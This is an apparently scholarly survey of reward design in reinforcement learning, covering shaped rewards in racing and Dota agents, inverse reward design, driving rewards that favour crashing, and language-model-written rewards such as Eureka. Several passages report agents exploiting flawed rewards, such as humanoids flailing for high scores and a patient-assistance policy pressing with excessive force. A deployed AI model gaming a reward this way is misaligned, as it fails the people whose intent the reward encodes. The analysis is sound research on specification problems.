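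Shaped rewards, which are added to speed up learning, can also affect the finished agent. While debugging, a member of OpenAI's team replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the new version beat the old one about 55% of the time. The shaped reward was about the same for both versions, so Berner and colleagues believe that training had no way to find this improvement. They do not know why zeros worked when other changes to the same numbers did not.

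The collision penalties in Gran Turismo come closest to being an explicit value. When Wurman and colleagues removed the general penalty, or all collision penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike. An agent can score well and still drive in a way that makes people refuse to race against it, so the researchers counted questionable collisions as well as team score.

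GT Sophy's off-course penalty enforces the racing rule of staying on the track, and it also helped the agent learn to drive fast. The agent gets no progress reward while off course even without the penalty, but removing the penalty lowered the share of laps that stayed within the boundaries from 98% to 90% and slowed the average lap from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. Removing the passing term lowered the team's score, as one would expect if progress alone teaches cars to follow. Drivers don't value passing in itself, but it may be the closest thing to winning that the agent can pursue with a ten-second horizon.

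The results of these tests also depend on the agent's skill and the other terms in the reward. An agent that cannot yet drive near other cars may need a penalty that a more skilled agent does not. If two terms overlap, each may look unnecessary when a researcher removes it alone.

### Driving rewards from text and from comparisons

Later work in Gran Turismo 7, a newer game in the series, tries to free engineers from writing such terms. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) start from a text instruction. They point out that people understand what it means to win races while showing good sportsmanship but find it hard to write as a formula.

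In their system, a language model receives the instruction and a description of what the agent can observe and do, and writes several reward functions, including the weights. Many similar systems, in which models write and revise rewards, need a numerical measure of success, but this one has none. A filter drops the rewards that agree least with preferences from earlier rounds, and an agent trains on each of the rest. A second model, which can interpret video, compares the agents in pairs and picks the best. One of the researchers watches that agent and writes comments, and the next round begins.

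Ma and colleagues report agents competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward experts had spent a long time refining, and new driving behaviours produced directly from text. They kept the instruction for the main experiment deliberately vague, so much of the idea of good racing came from other sources. The language model contributed what it had learned about physics and racing, the video model evaluated the results, and a person guided the process. The team also carefully named and commented the variables given to the language model. An agent that never sees a person can therefore receive human ideas about racing through models that learned from people.

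The search may also favour rewards that agents learn from quickly over rewards that would eventually produce better driving. To save time, each round trains agents for 300 epochs, a fifth of the 1,500 used for the final agents, and Ma and colleagues say the agents in these rounds have probably not finished learning.

Instead of asking a model to write the formula, researchers can also learn it from people's choices. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, trained reward models on comparisons in which a person says which of two pieces of driving is better. The usual method, cross-entropy, adjusts the reward model until the preferred driving has the higher total reward. If the model is confident and the person's answer contradicts it, the loss grows without limit, so a few mistaken answers can have a large effect. Their alternative is the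 loss

1 − y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two total rewards, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference between the rewards. The loss for one comparison never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy gives a loss of about 10 when α = 1 and the difference is 10 in the wrong direction. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, errors in the answers do not change the best reward if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

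They introduced this loss after a study in which specialists tuned the reward for a simulated Moon lander. The tuning remained laborious even when the specialists had feedback on how well their weights matched an expert's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues report that in Gran Turismo 7, rewards trained with the new loss captured particular driving preferences better than rewards trained with cross-entropy, and led to more distinct styles. They describe that difference as qualitative. A learned reward like this can carry a preference that nobody has put into words, but it has no separate terms for passing or rear-ending that a steward could read or a researcher could remove to see what changes.

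## Reading a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, 2017 to 2026

When people compare two examples of driving, their choices are evidence of what they value. The weights a designer chooses for a reward function can be weaker evidence. The designer who gave the toy walker c = 0.007 ranked standing still above running, but c = 0.0055 would have produced the same walk with that ranking reversed. If she settled on 0.007 because it was the first value she tried that made the body walk, it is no evidence that she would rather see it stand than run.

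In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of the goal, because the designer wrote it with certain settings in mind. Under their method, two possible goals are equally likely if they lead to the same behaviour in those settings, even if the designer wrote down one of them. They compare this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

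### Terrain the designer never considered

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum. Let φ be the list of quantities that an agent collects along a path, such as steps on grass and steps on dirt, and w the list of weights, so that the path earns w · φ (each quantity times its weight, added up). The designer has true weights w\* in mind but writes down proxy weights w̃ and tries them in a training environment, where the agent collects φ̃ on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a given proxy if the resulting behaviour is good by her true weights:

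P(w̃ given w\*) ∝ exp(β × w\* · φ̃)

The constant β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At zero she picks proxies at random, and at large values she almost always picks one that works as well as possible. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives the probability that her true weights are w:

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before anyone sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so a goal does not gain probability just because every possible behaviour scores well on it.

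For example (with invented numbers), suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point per step. One route takes six steps, three of them on grass, and another takes eight steps on dirt. The designer's reward sends the robot along the dirt. Suppose that, for her, a grass step is equally likely to lose 2 extra points or none, and that half of the possible proxy rewards lead to each route. If she minds grass, the dirt route is worth −8 to her and the grass route −12, so with β = 1 she writes a reward that leads to the dirt route 98% of the time. If she does not mind, the grass route is worth −6, and she writes such a reward only 12% of the time. Her choice therefore raises the probability that she minds grass from 50% to 89%. For a much less reliable designer, with β = 0.1, it rises only to 57%.

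Suppose the robot meets lava, which was not on the training map. The designer gave lava no weight, so a robot that takes her reward literally treats lava like dirt. If the straight route has six steps, two of them in lava, and the way round has ten steps on dirt, that robot scores the straight route −6 and the way round −10, so it drives into the lava.

The designer's zero weight on lava gives the inferring robot no evidence about what a lava step is worth to her. The agent would have taken no lava steps in training under any proxy she might have written, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. The robot's probabilities for that weight therefore do not change. If a lava step is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 on top of the usual cost, the straight route is equally likely to be worth −26, −6 or +14.

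The possible rewards for crossing the lava average −6, compared with −10 for going round, so a robot that maximises its average reward still drives into the lava, even though its estimate of the lava's reward is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their agent plan for the worst case among a sample of likely reward weights. The worst case for crossing is −26, so the agent goes round. The uncertainty comes from the inference, but people decided how cautious the robot should be about it.

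"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) tested this idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid that was 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and included 5% lava in the test. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor and instead observed 50 numbers for each cell. One version of the proxy reward was a linear fit to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target cells, so the value it gave lava was arbitrary. The agent that treated the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted still entered the lava less often than the agent that took it literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

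The same reasoning helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training later disagreed, much as a boat in the boat race could score points without winning. The literal agent followed whichever sensor the proxy used, while the inferring agent went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

A cautious agent that avoids unknown terrain also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the designer instead. They say that their model of a designer's mistakes is simple and that real designers may err systematically. In their experiments they picked the proxy themselves or at random, so they did not test whether people write rewards as the formula assumes.

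If a reward is evidence of what its designer wanted in one setting, the designer can write a reward for each of several settings. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants wrote either a separate reward for each grid world in a set or a single reward for all of them. No single world contained every feature, so a reward for one world had to be right only about the features in that world.

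### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Researchers can also check a reward by comparing its rankings with preferences that hardly anyone disputes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training simulated cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly with help from their authors, and developed eight checks. A reward that fails any of the top four in the table has a flaw, and failing any of the others is a warning.

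| Check | What it looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints on how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy alone | 13 of 19 papers, for example a penalty for changing lanes |
| Order of preferences | Outcomes ranked against human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same | 0.11 and 1.02 km per crash in the other two |
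| Loopholes | Bad habits that the reward encourages | A racing car that hugs the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Things people care about that have no term | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms for the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned to make an agent learn | All 8 author groups that described their process |
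| Incomplete description | Reward, discount, time step or ending left out of the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

To test the order of preferences in ten rewards, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could not test one reward, because collisions appear to be impossible in its task. Seven of the other nine favour the crash, including the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The CARLA reward gives 1 per metre of progress. For a one-kilometre trip, they calculate a total of 501 for the car that crashes, 0 for the parked car and 1,003 for a car that arrives. On their reading of the units, wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002, the amount added by a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

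The two remaining rewards rank the crash below staying parked, so for each there is a crash rate at which driving and parking are worth the same. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crossing that takes four seconds earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. If p is the probability of crossing safely, driving and waiting are equal when

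−1 = 0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving as long as the car covers more than 0.11 km per crash. The other reward, for driving through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues estimate that a car crashing 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would count as acceptable even under the more careful reward. The comparison is rough because they had to assume trip lengths and speeds, one of the nine tasks is a racing game, and a kilometre of crowds or intersections is more dangerous than an average kilometre of American road. These problems would not account for a 2,000-fold gap.

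The designers presumably did not want cars that crash every kilometre. But an agent penalized in full for its early crashes may learn not to drive at all, much as Sony AI's racing agent pulled over under heavy penalties. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that a true reward should not depend on how skilled the agent is. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the collision weight during training until it reaches its real value. Without such a schedule, the published weight reflects judgments about both safety and learning, and a reader cannot separate them.

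Tuning rewards by trial and error makes this mixture likely. Eight of the ten author groups told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Inverse reward design also requires knowing the setting that a designer had in mind, and only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

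Knox and colleagues prefer to take the exchange rates between outcomes from outside the training process. They propose measuring every outcome in money, since government agencies already use such figures. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a measure used to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Some outcomes are hard to price this way. For example, a reward for the share of the route completed treats a taxi that always stops halfway the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

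### Thirty specialists and a thirsty agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty to study how people write rewards. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

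Booth and colleagues first had a program try 5,196 such rewards with a simple learning algorithm. How well a reward worked depended heavily on the algorithm's settings. A reward of −1 for the first three conditions and 0.1 for the last kept the agent fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 6 with 0.99. Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards under different settings and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was low, between 0.04 and 0.12. It was also low, between −0.08 and 0.25, when they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. Absurd rewards do not explain this result, because all 107 suit the task at least when food and water are close together.

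Thirty students and researchers from four American universities, all with experience or training in reinforcement learning, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus of $10 for the ten best agents. The reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. Twenty-five of the 30 final rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water lay in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they lay in opposite corners, so 16 (53%) failed to express the task.

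Most of the failures came from judging each condition separately. One participant reasoned that having neither need is best and that being hungry is better than being thirsty, and wrote 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns about 0.3 on every step, or 60 over the game. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes for it has only about a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it becomes thirsty on the way, it earns −1 on each step back to the water. Of the 30 participants, 83% weighed conditions separately like this at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

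Booth and colleagues see support for inverse reward design in the many rewards that work in some layouts but not in others. Such rewards are reasonable evidence about the cases their designers pictured. The study also shows a problem with the method's formula, which assumes simply that designers are more likely to choose better rewards. These designers were instead rating how good each condition is, so their errors lean in one direction. An agent that knew this could read a reward of 0.3 as "better than being thirsty" rather than as a reason to stay at the water.

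The specialists also changed their rewards when they didn't need to. The plain reward, 1 for each step without hunger, was enough for every algorithm available, but 97% added something to it. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode and chose one that kept it fed for 0.2 with the same algorithm.

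Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the final reward suits one way of learning and not others. Their test somewhat favors that conclusion, because a difference of four steps per episode was enough to count. They also did not rerun the rewards with each participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may have chosen rewards that worked poorly for their own algorithm too. Either way, the final weights partly reflect which algorithm the person picked.

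### Measuring agreement with a person

Knox and colleagues' checks catch gross errors, but a designer who is adjusting weights needs to know whether a change brought the reward closer to what someone wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two outcomes is better, for a number of pairs, and the score compares these answers with the order that the reward gives. It is

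(A − D) / √((A + D + R) × (A + D + H))

where A is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, D the number on which they disagree, R the number that only the reward ranks as equal, and H the number that only the person ranks as equal. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a car that can arrive safely for a total reward of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option is a trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, which is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and so ranks above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take that risk, but otherwise ranks the options as the reward does. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer lowers the reward for a crash to −90, the risky trip is worth exactly as much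 as parking, and the score rises to 0.91. At −100, parking ranks above the risky trip, and the score is 1.

The score would also be 1 at −1,000, although that value rules out driving with even a 1% risk of a crash. The score can reveal disagreements only about pairs the person has judged. Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as all the outcomes begin in the same way, so a designer can add hints for learning this way.

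In the 2026 study of a simulated Moon lander, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people tune a reward with eight weights. One of the researchers acted as the client and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights to match the client's preferences. After each change, five of them saw the total reward of both clips in every pair, and the other six saw the same totals plus the score. Nobody had to train an agent between changes, the step that makes ordinary trial and error so slow.

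The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often the lander landed on its pad. The average rate was 0.63 for people who had seen the score and 0.20 for those who had not. People with the score also reported a 30% lower workload, but they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group.

The groups are small, and their averages don't show how individual results varied. The five people without the score had an average success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward landed on the pad nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. The lander's original reward reached 1.00, so good weights existed, but most of the unaided specialists did not find them.

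### Judging backflips instead of describing them

The practitioners were translating someone else's choices into weights by hand. A program can do the translation, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed with a simulated one-legged body that this can teach movements for which nobody has a formula. Their best-known example is a backflip, which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses in its teaching material to show how hard it can be to write a reward by hand. A reward for spinning backwards can favour tumbling along the ground, and a reward for height can favour a plain jump. Someone would have to add and balance terms for the take-off and the landing.

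In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A neural network learns to give every moment a reward, on the assumption that the chance of preferring a clip depends on its total:

P(first preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the totals for the two clips. If the first total is higher by 1, the person should prefer that clip 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The agent trains on the network's reward while the person goes on judging new clips. The backflip took about 900 such judgments, less than an hour of a person's time.

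A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so 900 choices carry at most about 113 bytes, roughly a line of text. The advantage of a person judging clips over a formula therefore can't be the quantity of information. The judge sees what the agent is doing and can reject a new trick when it appears, whereas a formula has to rule out every bad way of earning reward before training begins. Peng and colleagues' humanoid learned its backflip from a recording. No such recording exists for a one-legged body, but a judge doesn't need one, because they only have to recognise a better attempt.

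Where a short formula does describe the job, comparisons can be a poor substitute. In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues learned rewards for hopping forward from an average of about 5,700 comparisons per person. Agents trained on these rewards scored about 1,000 on the task's original reward, against about 2,500 for agents trained on that reward directly. Scoring them this way assumes the original reward is correct, and the people who judged the clips may not have agreed with it. On the Moon lander, agents trained on a reward learned from the client's 148 judgments landed on the pad 70% of the time with the new loss and 50% with the usual one, about as well as the practitioners who had the score to help them.

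### What nobody can read back

Both approaches face the problem that many rewards lead to the same behaviour. In the standard setting, doubling all the weights or adding a potential-based shaping term does not change which behaviour is optimal. Weights on things that never happen in training can take any value, as the lava weight could. Any c from 0.005 to 0.01 makes the toy walker walk, so even knowing exactly how the designer wants that body to behave would leave the penalty per watt uncertain by a factor of two. On a heavier body, that factor could decide whether it walks or stands.

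Comparisons narrow the range of possible rewards but do not identify a single one. Researchers at Sony AI used 1,429 comparisons to learn a reward for fast driving in Gran Turismo 7, and the progress term had a weight of 0.5 with one loss function and 7.0 with another. Inverse reward design has a related difficulty. A reward that produces odd behaviour could come from a careful designer with odd tastes or a careless one with ordinary tastes. The reward alone is not enough to tell which, so someone has to assume how competent the designer is and set the number β accordingly.

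Some preferences cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Suppose a delivery robot passes two doorways, and its designer wants it to keep to the same side at both but does not care which side. Left at both and right at both should be equally good, and mixing the two should be worse. If left-left and right-right both earn the highest possible total, then left and right must be equally good at each doorway. Left followed by right therefore earns the same total, whatever numbers the designer chooses. She can fix this by including the robot's earlier choice in its state, but she has to notice the need for that before she writes any weights.

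In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues examined in general terms the hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They found that it holds only for preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a further condition on how a preference between two futures carries over when both begin one step later. Knox and colleagues' crash rates rely on one of the four axioms, continuity, which requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is worth exactly as much as the middling one.

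A person who refuses to accept any risk of a crash for the sake of arriving violates the continuity axiom. With totals of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, driving is better than parking whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. With −1,000 for a crash, the limit is about 1%, and a larger penalty lowers it further but never to zero. Few people consistently refuse all risk, since anyone who gets into a car accepts some. For most designers, the harder problem is working out how much risk they would accept, and the eight author groups who tuned their driving rewards by hand were adjusting the accepted risk without measuring it.

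## Reward functions written by language models, 2023 to 2026

Tuning a reward by hand is laborious. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed most of this work to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. (The Ma here is not the one who later worked on Gran Turismo.) Their program repeats a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that defines what a reward can measure. The code contains no reward.
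2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs, each of which also reports the value of every term separately.
3. The program trains a policy on each reward and scores the policies with a fixed formula, the fitness function, which a person wrote.
4. The program sends the best-scoring reward back to GPT-4 with a record of how its terms and the score changed during training. Standard advice comes with the record, for example to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changed.
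5. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of that reward, and the loop returns to step 3.

A search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so the final reward was the best of up to 400.

One of their examples is a simulated hand that turns an object to target orientations, as Dactyl did. The first winning reward had a single term for closeness to the target. In the next round GPT-4 added what its accompanying text called a penalty for large angular velocities, and the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 targets in a row. The penalty is

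exp(−10 × (ω − 5))

for any spin rate ω above 5, and zero below that. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.00005 at 6. The term therefore penalizes an object that spins slightly too fast and ignores one that spins much too fast. Each draft got only one training run, so the higher score may be due to chance. The loop checks whether the score goes up, but not whether a term does what its description claims.

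### What counted as better

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. They report that GPT-4's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which the detailed results rate GPT-4's rewards "on par" or better (all 9 in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other).

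"Better" means a higher value of the fitness function, the same formula that had picked the winner in every round. These formulas are short.

| Task | Fitness function |
|---|---|
| Humanoid running | Distance gained |
| Four-legged robot following commands | Minus the errors in speed and turning rate |
| Opening a cabinet | 1 if it is open by more than 0.39 m |
| Turning an object in one hand | Targets reached in a row, each to within 0.1 radians |
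| Pouring from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 m of the bucket |

None of these tests measures energy use, smoothness or the look of the movement, and a robot can pass the kettle test without pouring any water. Ma and colleagues also tried Gym's humanoid, whose official reward includes a survival bonus and a penalty for effort. GPT-4's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official one. The fitness function was speed, so the comparison counted only one of the official reward's terms.

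Ma and colleagues also used learning settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned for the human rewards, but GPT-4's rewards still did better on most tasks.

The person who writes the task description can also get it wrong. The benchmark's description of the DoorOpenInward task is to close an open door, but the fitness function records a success when a distance named after the door handles is above 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. Two of the other three door tasks have the same mismatch. A reward function written to match the description would train the wrong movement, and the search could correct this only by using the fitness score.

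### Terms from the model, scores from a person

In this loop, GPT-4 chooses the terms, curves and weights instead of an engineer, using what it has learned from human writing and code. The humanoid task description mentions only speed, but one of GPT-4's drafts also rewarded a high torso, and the next added a penalty on large motor commands to save energy.

These preferences had little force, however. The later draft was

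exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(a/5)

where v is forward speed, h the height of the torso and a the size of the motor commands. At 4 metres per second, lowering the torso from 1.2 metres to 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.044, as much as running 0.1 metres per second more slowly. In the draft before, the same crouch was worth only 0.02 metres per second. The exponentials probably come from the prompt, which recommended them for keeping terms within a fixed range. GPT-4 had applied one to a speed with no upper limit, so the speed term climbed past 200 during training while the posture term stayed near 3.

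GPT-4 used numbers more effectively when it started from a human reward. In the kettle task, one hand has to hold the kettle and the other the bucket. The human reward led to success 11% of the time, and GPT-4's revision 91%. Both rewards use the distances from the fingers of each hand to its handle and from the spout to the bucket. In the human version, a metre of spout distance counts twice as much as a metre of finger distance, summed over the five fingers. In the revision, a metre of spout distance changes the reward by 10 and a metre of finger distance for the right hand by about 0.29, so the spout counts about 35 times as much.

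In the human version, bringing the second hand into range of its handle could also lower the reward. The spout term applied only when both hands were near their handles, and it was 0.5 minus twice the distance in metres from the spout to the bucket, so it was negative beyond 25 centimetres. The revised term is 1 minus twice the distance, which moves that limit to 50 centimetres. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. In this example, the model kept the person's choice of what to measure and changed how the measurements were converted into reward.

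### Twenty students and a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and that some goals, such as a stable gait, are hard to write as a formula. They therefore ran the loop on the humanoid with a person's comments instead of the score. The first policy moved in squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The second waddled like a duck with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. The team reached its final agent after four comments in everyday language.

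Twenty students not involved in the research watched videos, in random order, of the agent trained with human comments and the best agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. The study compares only two agents, but it is direct evidence that human feedback can make a movement look better with some loss of score.

GPT-4 did not turn the person's comments into rewards exactly as intended. After the complaint about squat jumps, it added a term labelled as a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The term reads two entries in the list of measurements that, according to the simulator code Ma and colleagues print, contain the forces at two joints. The force sensor readings come later in the list, so the term cannot detect a jump. Ma and colleagues describe GPT-4's rewards as clean and easy for people to inspect,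 and they are much tidier than some of the human ones, but a reader who trusts the labels could still be misled about what the agent is learning.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

Many researchers have since proposed changes to this loop, usually testing them on their own tasks with their own language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, puts 14 such methods into one framework and compares six of them on 21 tasks. The tasks cover robot arms handling objects, simple simulated bodies, a robot that assists a patient (from the Assistax benchmark) and a humanoid that walks or crawls (from HumanoidBench). One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

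| Method | What is distinctive | What ranked the rewards in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises only the best reward of each round | Benchmark's own reward |
| REvolve | Evolves several groups of rewards side by side | Benchmark's own reward |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of all earlier rewards | Benchmark's own reward |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers | Benchmark's own reward |
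| CARD | Writes one reward per round and can reject it before training | Nothing |
| RDA | Breaks the task into steps | A model's rating of video frames |

The "benchmark's own reward" is the hand-written reference reward that comes with each task, except on the object-handling tasks, where the researchers used a success signal instead. Claude never saw the reference rewards, but four of the six methods used them to choose which of its drafts to keep. The judgments of the people who wrote the benchmarks therefore still shaped the result.

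REvolve did best overall and was second only to RDA on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect given that it used about a tenth of the training. Later rounds improved results less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted weights and rarely changed a reward's structure.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

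- giving the model the last four turns of the exchange
- summarizing the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by whether the policy completes the task
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version

The 2026 team found no clear benefit from tips on reward design, the simulator's source code or separate feedback on each reward term. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that average scores fell by 28.6% without feedback on each term, but they used GPT-4 and different tasks, so both results may be correct. The 2026 team had expected several of its ideas to help, and their failure suggests that people's intuitions about how to improve a reward may be no more reliable than their intuitions about the reward itself.

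The team tried 24 simple variations of RDA on four tasks and stopped at one that clearly beat RDA. This method and a version of it that ranks by the reference reward took the top two places across all 21 tasks. They kept those places when the team left out the tasks used in development.

The researchers also measured the distance between the generated and reference rewards, using a metric that ignores potential-based shaping. On the object-handling tasks the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Ma and colleagues had found that GPT-4's rewards mostly correlated weakly with human ones and took this as a sign of novelty, but they used a cruder measure. Further rounds did not bring the rewards closer to the reference, and rewards closer to the reference did not score better.

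### High scores, unnatural movement

To check whether high scores reflected what people wanted, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated each clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and, except on the simple bodies, for naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected).

The two raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, where 1 means the same order, but they had only 24 and 17 rated clips in common, respectively. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each rater. When a rater unknowingly saw a clip again, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. A naturalness score would therefore be a noisy target even if it came from one person.

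The correlation between people's completion ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 for handling objects, 0.57 for the simple bodies, 0.36 for assisting a patient and 0.26 for the humanoid. People's ratings were higher than the benchmark scores on the assistance tasks, because they often could not tell from the camera's position whether the tool was touching its target. On the humanoid tasks, their ratings were far lower.

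The raters gave the humanoids the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings and were highly confident every time. Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the nine policies made the humanoid flail frantically.

Learning can produce strange movement even under a sensible reward, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. The reference reward is therefore at least partly at fault. For walking, it multiplies terms for standing upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort. A person reading that formula imagines someone walking, but none of those terms requires the robot to face forwards or put one foot in front of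 the other.

Another policy learned to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The benchmark also has a separate reward that represents human preferences, on which the policy scored poorly, but the search did not use that reward to pick the winner.

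Of 75 clips that people rated high on completion, only 11 (15%) were rated low on naturalness. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that better methods will widen the gap between completion and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback, since task descriptions specify what to achieve and mostly leave out how. This is a hypothesis, and the study did not track the gap as methods improved.

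A model that watches videos cannot yet reliably replace the reference reward. For poor and middling policies, Claude's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's were. For high-scoring policies, the average error of Claude's ratings was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly double that of the human raters. Claude also rated clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, until people noticed and re-rendered the videos. In the methods that rely on such ratings, the same model wrote the rewards and judged the results, so a blind spot could affect both.

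The study has other limits. Both raters knew its purpose, and they know these tasks better than most people. The researchers used only one language model, whose training data may have included the benchmarks, and they tested only simulated robots.

### Preferences inside the loop

In its original design, REvolve relies on people to judge behaviour. They watch pairs of videos and choose the better one, and the method turns their choices into ratings like those of chess players. It creates new rewards by changing or combining highly rated ones, and it adds people's written criticisms to the prompt. This design is meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. The 2026 comparison, however, replaced the human choices with the reference reward. REvolve's strong result there shows that its search works well, but it is not evidence that its movements look more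 natural.

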